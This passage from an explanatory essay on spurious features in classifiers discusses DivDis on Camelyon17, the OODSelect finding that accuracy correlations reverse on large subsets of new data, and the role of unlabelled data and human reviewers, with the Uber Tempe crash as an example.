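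This is a useful gain, but it does not show that DivDis separated two confounded features. Lee and colleagues did not identify a second feature that predicted the tumour labels. A new hospital may use different stains or scanners, which can make a classifier less accurate without giving the labels a second possible meaning. They also scored only tumour detection, so the result does not show what the other head learned.

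Other explanations are possible. Unlabelled images can help a network adjust to the look of a new hospital's slides, and several of the competing methods try to use them this way. Lee and colleagues also took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, and DivDis normally uses 16 labels from the new data to choose a head. Giving an ordinary pair of networks the same 16 labels would show how much that choice contributed. Grad-CAM images like those Lee and colleagues made for the digits and vehicles might show whether the two heads used different features.

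### What average scores hide

On benchmarks like Camelyon17, models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on new data. Researchers have often taken this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, to mean that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the pattern can hold on average but reverse in large subsets of the new data.

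Their method, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of different models on a benchmark's training data and recording which of the new examples each one gets right. It then looks for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models that are best on familiar data tend to do worst. Each new example j gets a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the search minimises

corr(a, b) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

Here *a* lists the models' accuracies on familiar data, *b* lists their accuracies on the weighted new examples, and corr is the correlation between them. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the subset close to the chosen size. Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlation on models that were not used in the selection.

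The table gives the largest subset they found for each benchmark with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Benchmark | New examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
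| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected ones. For the wildlife cameras, it fell from 0.89 to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the other pictures looked more like the training data, with centred bobcats in daylight.

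Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. On the chest X-rays, the reversal also persisted when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different architecture families.

A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how much one changes with the other, so the 77% does not mean that better models harm 77% of patients. Suppose better models do worse on 5,000 images and all models do equally well on another 50,000. The 55,000 images together would have almost the same negative correlation as the 5,000 alone. Wrong labels could also contribute to the negative correlation, since a better model's predictions are more likely to contradict them.

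The method also does not identify the spurious feature. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for a group of conditions affecting the lung's lining, compared with 61% of all the new images. The subset also differed in its mix of sex and race and in the share of images with support devices, such as tubes. Salaudeen and colleagues lacked the records to explain how the selected tissue images differed from the rest. They add that models may use features people cannot perceive, which would make it hard for a person to choose between candidate classifiers by inspecting them.

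These results are a reason not to rely only on DivDis's 90.4% average accuracy on Camelyon17. Its accuracy on the subsets where ordinary models go wrong would be better evidence that it avoids harmful features.

### Exceptions, unlabelled data and someone to ask

Exact correlation seems most likely when the way people collect the data forces it, as with the insects. A large collection from many sources is more likely to contain exceptions. If a fifth of pneumothorax images show no drain, reweighting them can work, provided someone marks them or the method can find them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting images by recorded attributes cannot expose a problem whose cause is missing from the clinical logs.

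Unlabelled data are often plentiful but lack the right mixture. Hospitals produce new X-rays every day, including some of untreated patients. However, the mix rate is the share of all images in which the features conflict, and most chest X-rays probably show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The rate would be far below the 0.5 that suits DivDis in a balanced pool. An archive from the same wards would also repeat the imbalance of the training data, so it might be better to collect images taken before treatment. In the insect project, every existing photograph came from a session with only one class, so someone would have had to take new ones in a different order.

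Uber may have had suitable recordings. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times with cameras recording continuously, and staff regularly reviewed parts of the video. The recordings could well have included people crossing away from crosswalks, but someone would have had to realise that those scenes mattered.

The time a person has to answer also varies. A radiologist could examine the chest X-rays at leisure, because the patients' care did not depend on the classifier under study. In the Uber car, the operator was supposed to correct the system but was looking down, and the system's warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that distraction by a phone was the probable cause of the crash.
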